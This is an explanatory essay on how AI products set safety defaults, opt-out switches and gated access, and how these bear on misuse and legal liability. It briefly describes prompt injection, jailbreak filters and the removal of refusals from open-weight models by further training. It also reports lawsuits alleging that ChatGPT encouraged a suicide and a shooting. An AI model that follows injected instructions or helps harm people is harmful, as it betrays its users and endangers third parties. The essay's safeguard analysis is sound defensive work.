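# Safety defaults and deliberate opt-out in AI products: effects on misuse and legal responsibility

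## What safety defaults are and what they are meant to change

AI products ship with protections such as filters that block certain content, prompts for a person to approve an action before the software takes it, and limits on who may use a feature. A safety default is a protection's setting before anyone changes it. A maker can lock a protection on, ship it on with an off switch, or leave it off until someone asks for it.

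An investigator might ask Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot her employer uses, to summarize witness statements about a violent assault. Copilot Chat filters violent and sexual content, hate speech and self-harm, so it blocks her request. She can then switch off "harmful content protection" in a menu and get her summary. Microsoft lists investigations and law enforcement among the switch's intended uses. She cannot turn the filter back on during that conversation, but it will be on again when she starts a new one.

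The safety default is the filter's starting position, and her use of the switch is an opt-out, a deliberate act that turns off or weakens a protection. Friction is the time, steps, cost or approval that the change requires. Here most of the friction falls on an administrator, who must first put her in a security group and apply a policy to that group. Microsoft advises limiting the group to people whose work calls for it. The systems engineer Tobias Asböck notes in *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that the policy is itself off until an administrator enables it. This is gated access, because she gets the switch only through her role. Other protections are locked, meaning that no customer gets a switch for them. These include the biosecurity safeguards and the defence against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack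 the model.

An acknowledgement is a recorded statement by which a person accepts a described risk before opting out. Microsoft's instructions to users do not mention one, although the administrator sees a warning that unfiltered answers may violate Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services. Anthropic does ask for an acknowledgement in Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software on a user's machine. The first time someone starts an interactive session with permission checks disabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the tool does without those checks. If they decline, the session ends. The program saves an acceptance, so the dialog does not appear again.

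### Two claims

Safety defaults with a deliberate opt-out rest on two claims: that fewer people will misuse a product if its protections are on by default, and that whoever turns a protection off takes on responsibility for what follows.

In 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in other countries defined "secure by default" software in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. Such software resists the most common attacks without any extra work by the user, and it makes customers "acutely aware" that they raise their risk when they leave the safe settings. The guidance also covers makers of AI systems. Under its first principle, manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, and the agencies do not conclude that making customers aware of the risk frees the manufacturer from responsibility for it.

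A safety default can reduce misuse without changing who is legally responsible, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot's filter starts on and any employee can switch it off with one click that leaves no record. Most employees may never touch the switch, so casual misuse falls. But when one of them uses it to write something vile about a colleague, nothing shows what he understood, and the maker's legal position may be no better than without the filter. Suppose instead that every developer who installs a coding agent clicks through the warning within a minute. The default has prevented nothing, because everyone works without the checks, but each developer has accepted responsibility on the record, and a court might give that weight.

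The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the behavioural claim requires counting misuse under different starting settings, since a signed acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone behaved better. The claim about responsibility depends on statutes and court judgments.

OpenAI has made a version of the responsibility claim in court. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI's filing blamed the boy's "misuse" and relied on a user agreement that forbids bypassing protective measures, according to International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was faulting the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. The case differs from the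 investigator's because OpenAI alleges that its user broke the rules, whereas Microsoft built the investigator a switch and her employer gave her permission to use it. Many more such disputes are coming. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from a single week in October 2026.

### Who causes the harm, and who suffers it

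"Misuse" covers people with very different motives, and some harm is accidental. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls it a safe default for the tool to ask before every file write and every command, and warns that skipping these checks can have destructive outcomes. It gives mass deletion of files as an example of a destructive action. (On several subscription plans, Anthropic now starts users in a middle setting, where a second model screens the actions and most of the prompts disappear.) An approval prompt can prevent an accident by making the user look at the action first. Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting prompts unread after seeing many of them, removes that benefit.

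Opportunistic misuse comes from people who misuse a product only when it is easy. An employee who would never install special software to write a degrading sexual story about a colleague might still ask the company chatbot for one if it would comply. A safety default is most likely to deter this kind of user, because having to ask an administrator to turn it off may be enough to put him off.

Determined misuse comes from people who will work to get around obstacles. A criminal who wants malicious code will open a menu, tick a box and lie about his occupation, so a default that can be changed this way should do little to stop him. A locked protection can do more, but only if he has no comparable tool to turn to. Otherwise he may move to another product, which is called displacement. A fall in total incidents after a change of default could therefore consist almost entirely of fewer pranks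 and mistakes, with no fall in the most serious cases.

It also matters who is harmed. If the investigator finds the unfiltered summary distressing, the harm falls on the person who chose to see it, but the colleague in the degrading story made no such choice. An acknowledgement can bind, at most, the person who gave it. Under the law of civil wrongs, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. That duty does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. Sharkey (2024) recounts in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that people injured by a product could once sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. The early twentieth-century case *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that rule, and a driver, or a pedestrian hit by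 the car, could then sue the manufacturer.

Third parties are now suing AI companies. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument depends on what the company could foresee, not on any terms the gunman accepted.

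### What the user had in mind

Criminal guilt usually depends on the defendant's mental state, or mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal statutes, distinguishes four mental states. In the examples below, a contractor switches off a coding agent's approval prompts, and the agent then destroys a client's records.

| Mental state | What it requires, where the offence involves a result | Example |
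|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | He wants the records gone, and turns the prompts off so that nothing interrupts the deletion |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He only wants a quick clean-up, but he has seen that the script the agent will run wipes the records every time |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | He knows that the agent has deleted the wrong folders before and can reach the records, and lets it run anyway |
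| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | He never checks whether the agent can reach the records, though any careful contractor would |

In all four rows the contractor turned the prompts off on purpose, but his attitude to the loss of the records differs. The Code applies the mental state to each element of an offence, and the destruction of the records is one of those elements, so showing that he opted out deliberately does not establish that he destroyed the records deliberately.

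The boundary between recklessness and negligence matters because the Code requires at least recklessness when the definition of an offence names no mental state. A contractor can then be convicted only if he noticed the danger and carried on. Proof that he read a warning would be evidence that he noticed the danger. He cannot always protect himself by not looking, because when an offence requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless he actually believes that it does not.

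### Who pays

Civil cases are mostly about compensation. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim damages. The most common ground is negligence, which here means a failure to take reasonable care. This is a lower bar than negligence as defined in the table, because the plaintiff need not show a gross deviation. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a developer whose researchers, while testing a model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The developer may be liable for failing to guard against that.

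Under strict liability, a defendant must pay damages even if it took all due care. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own might conceivably count as such an activity. They add that courts are reluctant to recognize new ones and seldom apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to things the maker has already sold.

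How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and went down with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and nobody on board saw the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced the owner's duty to three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

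B < P × L.

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. He also stressed that the danger varies with time and place, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but he accepted that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes.

The formula can be applied to a hypothetical firm that runs a coding agent on its clients' data, with an approval prompt before deletions as the safety default. Without the prompt, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a wrongful deletion that costs clients $500,000, so the expected loss (P × L) is $10,000 a year. Answering the prompts takes $4,000 of staff time a year. Because this burden is smaller than the expected loss, the firm should keep the prompt. A prompt before every command might take $60,000 of staff time a year, and under the formula the firm would not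 have to add it.

That calculation assumes that the prompt stops every wrongful deletion. If tired staff approve most requests unread and the prompt catches only one bad deletion in four, it saves $2,500 a year but costs $4,000, and on these figures the law no longer requires it. This connects the two claims, because how much care the law requires depends partly on how well the precaution works on real people. The burden also includes whatever legitimate users lose, such as the investigator's summary.

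Product liability is the branch of tort law for defective goods, and two of its concepts matter most for defaults. One is the design defect, which Sharkey describes as a danger in the blueprint, present even when the maker built the product exactly as planned. Most US courts have the jury weigh the design's benefits against its risks. Fewer courts use a stricter test, which requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk. A plaintiff who complains that a filter was off by default can point to an unusually cheap alternative, the same product with the filter on.

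The other concept is failure to warn, meaning the maker did not tell users about a non-obvious risk when it should have. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that disabling permission checks leaves them with no protection against prompt injection. A maker that offered the same option without that warning would risk a claim from a user whose agent followed instructions on a malicious web page.

Whether these doctrines apply to AI is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) thought that courts usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product. Sharkey (2024) argued that mass-marketed systems such as ChatGPT should count as products because one design can cause harm on a very large scale.

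In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, engaged. He dropped his phone, looked for it on the floor, ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old bystander. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla could have built in both protections and switched them on. Under comparative fault, which divides responsibility between parties, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

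The verdict required Tesla to pay the bystander's side more than $42 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. If McGee, the driver, had sued over his own injuries, his 67 per cent share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) records a brief in which business groups urge the appeal court to reject any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

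## Deciding which protections can be switched off, and by whom

For each protection, a maker has to choose whether to lock it on, let any user switch it off, let only approved users switch it off, or leave it off by default. The choice should depend on how severe and lasting the harm could be without the protection, whether third parties would suffer it, how many people have a legitimate need to work without the protection, whether anyone can check that need, and how often the protection blocks harmless work.

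### A sorting procedure

A designer can work through those facts in four steps.

1. Describe the worst realistic result of turning the protection off. If someone could die or suffer other lasting harm, or if people who never agreed to the risk could be badly hurt, users should not be able to turn it off on their own say-so. Go to step 2. Otherwise go to step 3.
2. Find out who has a legitimate need to work without the protection. If such people exist and can prove who they are and what they do, use gated access. If there are almost none, or if an impostor could pass the check as easily as they could, lock the protection.
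3. Compare the harm the protection prevents with the harmless work it blocks. If it mostly gets in the way, leave it off and let those who want it turn it on. Otherwise ship it on with an off switch.
4. If a locked or gated protection still blocks a lot of harmless work, make the protection itself more precise before giving more people the switch.

Step 1 includes grave harm to the user because a suicidal person may be the one who most wants a self-harm protection switched off, and their acknowledgement of the risk would be worth little.

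Step 3 requires real counts because harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 requests a day, of which 50 are harmful. It catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, which is 45, and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest, which is about 1,000. Only about 4 per cent of its blocks are justified. Wrongly blocking 1,000 requests a day may be acceptable if the 45 were attempts to culture a pathogen, but the filter is hardly worth having if they were crude jokes.

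A block on generating sexual images of children, for example, is locked at step 2, where the procedure ends. Such images do grave harm to children, and hardly any customer has a lawful reason to ask for them.

The steps give a different result for a block on writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. An exploit can shut down a hospital's computers, so step 1 rules out a simple switch. But penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, write exploits for a living. Gated access seems suitable because they have clients, certificates and published work that a maker can check.

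The third case is the violence filter that stopped the investigator's summary in Copilot Chat. An unpleasant summary does little lasting damage, so the right default depends on how much harmless work the filter blocks. In most offices it blocks very little, so it should be on by default, with an option to turn it off. Microsoft goes further and lets only certain roles turn it off, which adds little burden because an employer already knows who its investigators are. This restriction also makes the degrading story about a colleague harder to produce. In a tool for writing video game dialogue, the same filter would constantly interrupt ordinary work, so it makes more sense to have it off by default. Developers therefore have to decide again for each product which protections should be on and who can turn them off.

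The same facts help to settle who should be able to switch off a protection. An employer knows which of its staff are investigators, and a game studio knows how old its players are. But the developer should decide whether protections against weapon-making can be switched off. Employers and game studios are not well placed to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the people at risk from that weapon are not their customers.

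The procedure disadvantages people who have a real need but cannot prove it. A self-taught security researcher with no employer or certificates gets the same answer at step 2 as an attacker posing as a researcher. Relaxing the check for the researcher would also make it easier for the attacker to pass.

### What current products allow

The table compares four products. Two of them, Google's Gemini API and Microsoft's Foundry, let other companies build AI models into their own software. The Gemini entries come from Google's *Safety settings*, and the Foundry entries come from Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. The entries for Copilot Chat come from Microsoft's instructions for that product, and those for Claude come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

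| Product | Default | Who can change it | Friction | Scope of the change | What stays locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Adjustable filters off, from Gemini 2.5 onwards | The deployer | A setting in the code for each category | One request | Child-safety blocks and other built-in protections |
| Microsoft Foundry | Blocks violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity | Any customer can move the threshold; only approved customers can turn the filters off | A menu for the threshold; an application for turning filters off | A model deployment, an agent or a single request | Blocking of high-severity content, for customers without approval |
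| Copilot Chat | On | The user, once an administrator has enabled the switch | A security group and a policy, then a menu | One conversation; the next starts with the filter on | Defence against prompt injection; copyright, biosecurity and image protections |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Cybersecurity and biology safeguards on | Nobody; vetted customers can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards | An application with checks of identity and work | The accounts, roles or workspaces that hold the approval | Bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks and other listed acts |

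Similar filter settings can be based on different measures. Foundry's thresholds are based on severity, or how bad the content is, while the Gemini API's are based on the estimated probability that the content belongs to the category. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A classifier might give the first a higher probability of being violent, although many readers would find the second worse. A deployer who chooses "Block few" on the Gemini API therefore blocks the content that most clearly fits the category, which may not be the most harmful. On Google's cloud platform, filters that a deployer configures through the API use both scores by default, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, but those set in the web console use only probability.

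Microsoft's labels for Foundry's filter settings contradict its description of how they work. It describes "Low" as flagging everything of low severity and above, and "High" as flagging only the most severe content, which makes Low the strict setting. Yet it labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". An administrator who relies on these labels to tighten a filter will loosen it instead, so she should test the setting with sample content.

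Foundry may also let fewer customers turn filters off than it appears to. In its guide to the older version of the portal, Microsoft said that only "managed customers" could apply for full control and that it was not possible to become one, so other customers had no way to get it.

Google and Microsoft have made opposite choices about some protections. Google's cloud platform always blocks answers that expose sensitive personal information, such as national ID numbers. Microsoft's comparable filter in Foundry is a preview feature and is off by default.

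Microsoft also treats protection against prompt injection differently in two of its own products. Customers cannot turn it off in Copilot Chat, but in the older Foundry portal it is off by default. The portal's shield against users who try to talk the model out of its rules is on by default, and any customer can turn it off. Some of this has a practical reason, since the prompt injection shield works only if the deployer marks which parts of a request are documents, and some products never read documents. But a deployer who later lets a product read customers' email has to remember to turn the shield on.

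### Which setting wins

A protection may be set one way on the model, another way on the product built from it and a third way on a single request. Which setting takes effect then depends on the rules for when each level inherits the setting above it and when it can override it.

In Foundry, a guardrail is a set of filters. A deployer can attach one guardrail to a model and another to an agent, which is a model that can also use tools such as a search engine or a database. An agent inherits the model's guardrail unless the deployer gives it one of its own, which replaces the model's completely, even where it is weaker.

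Suppose a bank's security team sets its model to block violent content of medium severity and above. Another team builds a customer-service agent on that model and gives it a guardrail that blocks only high-severity violence. The agent now lets medium-severity violence through, but the security team wouldn't discover this by inspecting the model, because the model's own setting hasn't changed. The second team didn't need Microsoft's approval, since any customer may move a threshold.

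A protection can also be missing because the deployer never added it. In an example from Microsoft, an agent's guardrail checks the user's question and the final answer for violence, but not what the agent sends to its tools or what they send back. Microsoft's approval process doesn't cover this omission because it applies to turning a filter off. An auditor has to check the agent's guardrail at all four points: the question, the tool call, the tool's response and the answer.

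Deployers on both platforms can change the filter settings for a single request. A Foundry deployer can name a different filter configuration in a request, which overrides the one set on the model deployment. A Gemini deployer sets the filters request by request. This helps a firm that serves both schools and crime novelists through one system. It also means a screenshot of the settings page does not prove which filters applied to a given conversation.

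Copilot Chat has the simplest rule, because no opt-out carries over into the next conversation. However, Microsoft tells administrators that agents keep their default filters, but tells users that the opt-out also works in its agents. Administrators should therefore test the opt-out on an agent before enabling the policy.

### Why Google's filters now start off

With older Gemini models, the API's adjustable filters were on by default. Google blocked prompts and answers that had a medium or high probability of being unsafe, and a deployer who wanted less filtering had to ask for it. From Gemini 2.5 onwards, the filters are off unless the deployer turns them on.

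Google's stated reason is "the model's inherent safety". The filters are separate classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, but the model itself is also trained to decline harmful requests. If it already declines nearly everything the filters would catch, they add little except wrongly blocked answers. Google advises deployers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. For a general writing or coding tool, step 3 would produce the same result if the model is as safe as Google believes.

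Google gives no figures with this explanation, and a second layer can matter even when the first is good. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, so it answers 100 out of 10,000. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those leaves 10, so removing the filter multiplies the harmful answers by ten. The real effect is probably smaller, because wording that gets past the model will sometimes get past the filter too. But the model's training is least reliable against people who deliberately try to defeat it. Google offers a filter for their prompts, in a category called "jailbreak", but it is off by default like the others.

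Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists built-in protections that no deployer can modify or disable. They cover severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

The change also removes evidence of a deployer's decision to go without filters. When the filters were on by default, a deployer who wanted them off had to write that into the code, and the line would normally have a date and an author. Now that they are off by default, the code records a choice only when a deployer turns a filter on. A deployer who studied the risks and decided against filters has the same code as one who never learned that the filters existed.

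A deployer who turns off filtering can lose a second kind of record, the safety ratings of each answer. Google has two settings that let everything through. With "Block none", Google still returns its classifiers' ratings, so a deployer can see how often users produce violent or hateful text and can use the ratings to build her own moderation. With "Off", the default, it returns no ratings. On the cloud platform, not every customer can use "Block none" with finished models, so a deployer who wants to measure misuse without blocking anything may have to build her own classifier or ask for access.

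### Defaults inside the model

The behaviour a model learned in training also has defaults, which remain when the filters are removed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates rules that only OpenAI can change from defaults that users or deployers (OpenAI's "developers") can override. OpenAI aims for few fixed rules and more defaults.

Each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should decline because a fixed safety rule outranks the request. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should insult the user because the request generally outranks a default against abusive language.

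In the roast example, the user opts out of a protection by asking in plain words, without seeing a menu or accepting a warning, and the conversation is the only record. The procedure would allow this because the insults are aimed at the person who requested them. If he asked for a roast of a classmate to post online, his request alone would not be enough, because the classmate would bear the harm.

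Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its models, including a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour in which Claude should never engage. Elsewhere, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and let the model judge the situation, because people can apply rigid rules badly in cases nobody foresaw. It concedes that firm rules are more predictable and easier to test.

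A deployer cannot switch off a model's built-in protections as directly as she can switch off a filter. If she writes in her standing instructions that the users are emergency doctors, the model will take that into account when one of them asks about lethal doses. This gives the model a reason to answer but does not guarantee that it will, so she should test it with a range of questions. Anthropic's constitution also covers only the company's general-access models, and the company says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. A deployer who switches between the two kinds therefore cannot assume that the defaults will stay the same.

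### Gated access: checking the person

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses two examples to explain why it is hard to filter biology requests. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme can send identical requests, and a capable attacker will make a harmful request look like ordinary research. If the text of a request isn't enough to distinguish the two, the product's maker has to find out who is asking.

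Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Both cost the same, so the looser safeguards are the only advantage of Mythos.

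Anthropic launched Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, with safeguards that blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. A classifier detected these questions and passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model, so even people asking about their own blood tests got the weaker model. Anthropic accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months, and because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. This is an example of step 4, because the protection stayed locked on while becoming more precise.

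Professional researchers gained much less from the change, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scores 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 74.6 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. That average difference of 0.7 points is trivial for most scientists, but the safeguards may affect most of a virologist's working day.

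Anthropic has deliberately set a wide safety margin. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also kept some harmless cybersecurity requests blocked, while allowing everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities.

For cybersecurity, the gate has three levels. Anthropic introduced them in October 2026 to replace a single level of access.

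| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

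Anthropic requires more evidence for more dangerous kinds of access. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID, describe their work and possibly take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and produce a recent client document. These checks favour people with paperwork, and an independent researcher cannot get Red Team Access in their own name, however skilled they are.

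Anthropic can confirm that a firm does security testing, but it cannot predict what each employee will ask for, so it keeps other controls in place after approval. It generally requires customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it prohibits some acts at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. If an organization that manages access through Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose that access until the organization is back within the limit.

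Approval does not pass automatically from a deployer to its customers. A security company may use its access on its own systems but needs separate permission to use it for clients. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the unlocked model themselves. This inheritance rule is stricter than Foundry's and prevents one company's approval from giving access to everyone who buys its software.

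A deployer can provide the setting that switches off a protection while the developer still decides who may use it. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes how this works in its coding tool. An administrator with authority to apply for her company opens a settings page, reads the programme's terms and clicks "I understand". Anthropic itself then reviews the application, and if it approves, the administrator can turn on the option for particular models. She therefore acknowledges the terms on the company's behalf before any engineer uses the unlocked model.

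OpenAI runs similar gates for biology. It asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and requires a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The last condition lets a reviewer compare the request with the institution's usual work. A cancer institute that asks for help with tumour proteins is easier to believe than a marketing agency with the same request. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions that have contracts with the company, and acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

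### When the weights are public

Locks, switches and gates all depend on the maker or a trusted partner running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

The maker of a downloadable model can supply filters, but these are separate programs that users can choose not to run. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of its weights and takes more effort to remove, but a user can do so by training their copy further on examples in which the model complies. A licence may forbid this, but the maker cannot see what happens on a private machine or take the copy back.

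On a hosted product, every user who wants to opt out has to go through the same steps, but with public weights, one skilled person can remove the protections and upload the result for everyone else to download. Gating access to the weights also fails, because a person who cannot pass the check can use someone else's copy.

A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Suppose the developer's previous model scored 30 per cent on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90 per cent without the removal. If the removal lowers that to 80 per cent, the new model is still far more capable of attacks than the old one.

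A result like that is plausible, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, and the developer will want the model to keep those skills. Someone with attack material and computing power could also try to train the missing knowledge back in, although that is harder than leaving out a filter.

Removing material from the training data also weakens the model for every user. A penetration tester who downloads the weights gets the same model as a criminal, and the developer cannot unlock that version for her after checking her credentials. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to answer step 1 before release. If the worst realistic result is grave and removal does not reduce the ability enough, the developer can keep control only by withholding the weights.

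## Predicting how many users will leave a protection on

When a protection is on by default but users can turn it off, its effect on misuse depends on how many users leave it on, and which ones. Research on defaults gives a starting estimate of the number. Most of that research concerns pensions, organ donation and purchases, where few people badly want to opt out, so the estimate may be too high for a filter that blocks something the user wants.

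### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons people keep a default: ease, endorsement and endowment. Changing a default takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may treat it as their reference point, so changing it feels like a loss, which bothers most people more than an equal gain pleases them.

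Three things discourage an office worker from turning off her chatbot's violence filter. She would have to find the menu, she probably assumes that her employer had a reason for the setting, and switching it off feels like losing a protection. A colleague who wants a degrading story about a co-worker does not care what the employer recommends and would not mind losing the filter, so little except the effort discourages him.

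The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large US company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically and letting them decline. Previously, employees had to sign up. Participation was 49 per cent among recent hires under the old rule and 86 per cent among people hired under the new one. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea compared people hired at different times and did not assign them at random, but a gap of 37 points is too large to be explained by slight differences between the two groups.

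In a 2003 study of organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein first ran an online experiment that asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 per cent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to donate and 79 per cent when there was no default. Anyone could change the answer with one click, so effort explains very little of the gap between the two defaults, and the other two mechanisms must account for most of it.

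Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Where people had to register as donors, between 4 and 28 per cent had done so. Where the law presumed consent, at least 86 per cent had not opted out. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that the gap was wider than in the experiment because opting out in real life required forms, phone calls and letters.

Actual donations changed much less. After adjusting for differences such as transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of 16 per cent. Families can object and doctors can hesitate even when the person has not opted out. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), describes presumed consent as one of many factors affecting donation rates. Similarly, an AI maker may find that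 nearly everyone has left a content filter on and still see only a modest fall in misuse, because the filter misses some requests and some people switch to other products.

Changing a default can also annoy people into opting out. When the Dutch legislature proposed presumed consent for organ donation, refusals rose sharply for a while, and some came from people who had previously agreed to donate. A maker that turns on a new filter in an existing product may see a similar temporary rise in opt-outs from customers who would have left the filter on if it had been there from the start.

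### The size of the effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, taken from 35 articles and involving 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake of the pre-selected option by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

Effects vary widely around the average. In 46 of the 58 comparisons the default had a clear effect in the expected direction, in ten it had no clear effect, and in two it backfired. The effect of a single default can also differ greatly between groups. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite a study that tested one default on 11 pools of participants and found effects from about d = 0.2 to about d = 0.9.

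For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a conversion that lets a designer turn these figures into shares of users. If p₀ is the share who end up with the protection when it ships off, and p₁ the share when it ships on, then

d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀.

Suppose that 30 per cent of users would turn on a filter that was off by default. Making it on by default would raise the share using it to 40 per cent if d is 0.2, to 63 per cent if d is 0.68, and to 73 per cent if d is 0.9. A designer who used the average d of 0.68 as a forecast could overestimate the protected share by more than 20 points if the true value were 0.2.

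Some of the failures involve so-called defaults that still require people to act. Szaszi and colleagues describe a trial in which fewer people came for a colonoscopy when they received an appointment by post than when they had to book one themselves. People who received an appointment still had to attend it to be examined, whereas a content filter keeps working if the user does nothing.

To find out what makes some defaults stronger, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each study's design relied on the default looking like a recommendation, looking like the status quo, or taking effort to change. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects. Surprisingly, effort made no measurable difference, but the studies hardly varied it. The effort required by real opt-outs varies far more. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ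 donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. The null result is therefore weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

Defaults also worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold their environmental preferences more strongly. If they are right, a default should also have little effect on someone determined to misuse a product.

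### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers often don't publish studies with disappointing results, so the average effect across published studies is too high. This problem is central to a debate about nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Defaults are one kind of nudge, as are reminders, clearer labels and comparisons with neighbours.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as expected if small studies with poor results go unpublished. They calculated that severe publication bias would bring the overall average close to zero, but judged that the data only partly supported assuming bias that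 severe.

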